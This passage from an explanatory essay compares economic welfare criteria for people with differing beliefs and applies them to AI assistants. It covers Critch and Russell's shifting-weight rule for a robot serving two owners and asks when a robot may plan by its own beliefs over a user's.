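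The test is easy to pass because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Abigail is sure that a joint investment will pay only her, and Bart is sure that it will pay only him. The investment passes because it would pay them both in a third state, which they both rule out. Gilboa and colleagues admit that a pure bet could pass in the same way if a far-fetched state of eternal bliss were added to the model. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

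Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, in which each party must also think the deal is good for the others. Suppose the founder, Ada, will have to work 16 hours a day for three years. She thinks success is 90 percent likely, while her investor, Babbage, thinks it is 30 percent likely. At 30 percent he still expects a profit, but he would advise against taking Ada's side of the deal. The deal passes the no-betting test but can fail this one. An honest assistant seems to need something like the stricter test, because a robot that, given its own beliefs, wouldn't recommend a plan to the person is in Babbage's position.

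Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, give less weight to what people prefer given their own beliefs. They describe a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about a pillow's filling. Joe was 90 percent sure that it was natural down, and Bob was 90 percent sure that it wasn't. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow. Each expected to gain $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever was right.

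Under Brunnermeier and colleagues' belief-neutral criterion, one outcome is better than another if total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are usually all the weighted averages of the parties' beliefs. The criterion therefore favors leaving the pillow alone, whereas the no-betting test gives no ranking, because both men wanted the bet. The belief-neutral criterion also gives no ranking if Bob thinks the filling is poisonous and that exposing it would bring a benefit of $100, because the bet is then worthwhile by his beliefs and wasteful by Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases.

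They also say that the criterion isn't designed to judge one person's mistake in isolation, such as an investor putting most of her money into one company. Applying it to a single person and her robot, as in the river example, therefore extends it. It resembles a rule they mention by Truman Bewley, under which someone with several possible beliefs leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them. If the woman is already walking toward the old bridge, the robot would let her continue.

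The criterion can expose a mistake that many people share. If motorists all know the average accident rate but each thinks only other people will have accidents, they can't all be right about themselves. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that this inconsistency can justify a seat-belt law without anyone working out each driver's real risk.

Considering only beliefs that lie between those of the parties can still lead to error, as a puzzle in Mongin's paper shows. Suppose one ball in a hundred in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Both draw white. Each will be 99 percent sure that the total number of white balls drawn is odd, because the other person probably drew black. An observer who hears both beliefs can work out that both drew white and that the total is even. Yet any average of their beliefs still gives a 99 percent probability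 that it is odd. Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly set private information aside, and they let the planner widen the set of reasonable beliefs. A person and a robot with different evidence could make the same mistake as the two people at the urn, so they should compare their evidence before comparing forecasts.

### A robot with two owners

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) ask how a robot should serve several principals with different goals and beliefs. They look for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each principal judges by their own beliefs.

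In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

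A robot that gives each owner's interests a fixed weight can't follow this policy. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that, whatever the cake's color, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and splits it if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot can break the tie by color, but at least one owner still does worse than 27.

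The weights therefore have to change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the rule that the later papers develop. After a series of observations o, the robot chooses the action that maximizes

w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[U_B]

Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights, and P_A(o) and P_B(o) are the probabilities Alice and Bob gave to those observations, given the robot's actions. Each expectation uses that owner's updated beliefs. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

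The proof treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary hidden coin toss. The toss decides whether the robot is in the world Alice describes, where only her goals count, or the one Bob describes, where only his do. As the robot learns whose description fits its observations, it shifts its efforts toward that owner's goals. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for some mixture of this kind. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights do not change.

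They tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. The robot's two owners wanted it to reach different goals. One thought that every move would succeed, and the other thought that the robot would slip on a fifth of its moves. When the ice was not slippery, the robot set off toward the goal of the owner who expected slips, but turned around after eight successful moves. When the researchers made the ice slippery, the weight of the owner who had thought slips impossible fell to zero after the first slip.

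### Whether the shifting weights are fair

The case for the rule is that both owners accept it in advance and each expects to gain. In the reports NIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer added in its favor that owners have less reason to misstate their beliefs if bad predictions reduce their influence. Another reviewer doubted that people would agree to the rule, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favors somebody else, and because they may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

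Small differences in accuracy can quickly shift most of the weight to one person. Suppose a couple shares a household robot and starts with equal weights. Every day, the first partner gives a 90 percent probability to something that then happens, and the second gives it 80 percent. After 30 days, the second partner has less than 3 percent of the weight. Being a slightly worse forecaster seems a poor reason to have almost no say in decisions such as what to eat for dinner. That partner may also want to leave the arrangement by then. In the frozen-lake test, the owner who expected slips predicted a high reward until the robot turned around, and a much lower one afterward.

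The agreement in advance is also less impressive in light of the economists' criteria.

| Criterion | The bet on the cake's color, compared with an equal split |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto principle | The bet is better, because each owner expects 27 instead of 20 |
| Mongin's objection | The agreement carries no weight, because it depends on contradictory predictions |
| No-betting Pareto dominance | No ranking, because Alice gains only if red is more than two thirds likely and Bob only if it is less than one third likely |
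| Belief-neutral criterion with equal weights | The split is better, because it is worth 40 in total under every belief and the bet is worth 30 |

The belief-neutral verdict doesn't depend on adding up the two owners' rewards. By Alice's beliefs, the bet gives her 27 and Bob 3. A robot could instead ignore the color, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7, and otherwise split it. Alice would then get 27 and Bob 6.

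These results suggest separating trust in a person's forecasts from concern for that person, which the shifting weights combine. A robot can learn whose forecasts to trust without learning to care less about the person who forecasts badly. But both owners may find such a robot less attractive beforehand. This matters to Critch and Russell, who hope that better terms for sharing will keep rival nations from racing to build separate AI systems. A rule that both nations will accept may be worthwhile for that purpose, even if it amounts to a bet. However, Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Many couples, and probably many governments, could settle part of their disagreement by exchanging evidence.

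### Beliefs that belong to a way of life

All of these criteria separate beliefs from values, which can't be done from behavior alone. Gayer and colleagues note that someone who chooses apples may differ from a banana eater in belief, if she thinks apples are healthier, or in taste, if she simply likes them. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a more radical view, in which subjective probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of choice, so the oil bet is not a special case.

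Some beliefs are hard to separate from values even in principle. Suppose a woman asks a robot to plan a week-long walk to a shrine where she believes a saint is buried, but the robot thinks the bones are someone else's. If the robot plans by its own beliefs, she can't achieve her aim of praying beside the saint and may as well stay at home. Overriding her belief in this way seems wrong, whereas keeping her off a rotten bridge she believes is safe does not. Her belief about the bones is connected to her faith, her friends and how she spends her year, so replacing it would do more than correct a prediction.

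Asking what she would want if informed doesn't give a clear answer. She might go anyway for the company, or she might lose her faith and never walk anywhere again. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) poses the simpler question of whether an AI should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves this open, but the case is simpler because the missing fact is specific and his other goals would survive learning it. Even then, what he would want if informed may not be what is best for him. Mongin gives the example of a man who prefers to go on smoking although he knows that stopping would be better for him.

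Too much information can also spoil what a person wants. A reader who has ordered a detective story would no longer want it if she knew the ending, but a robot shouldn't cancel the order. One fix is to ask what the informed reader would advise for the uninformed one, and she would presumably say to deliver the book. But the informed adviser may have very different values from the person she advises. If the pilgrim would need ten years of historical study to share the robot's view of the bones, she might by then find shrines quaint and have little sympathy for her earlier self. The robot would have to predict the advice of this hypothetical scholar, and nothing the actual pilgrim does could show that the prediction was wrong.

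It is safer to ask the real person about one fact at a time, for example whether she would still take the bridge if it were likely to collapse. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers such questions a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. A smoker who thinks health warnings are exaggerated may not seriously imagine that they are true.

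*Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what they preferred, but it proposes only that an AI should not increase, on average, the factual errors that shape a person's preferences. It adds that designers should apply this rule cautiously where reliable evidence is scarce. A robot that follows the rule may plan the pilgrimage but may not invent relics to make the trip more appealing. Avoiding new errors is only part of helping, though, because the rule also permits the robot to take the woman across the rotten bridge without warning her, since her beliefs would be no worse than before.
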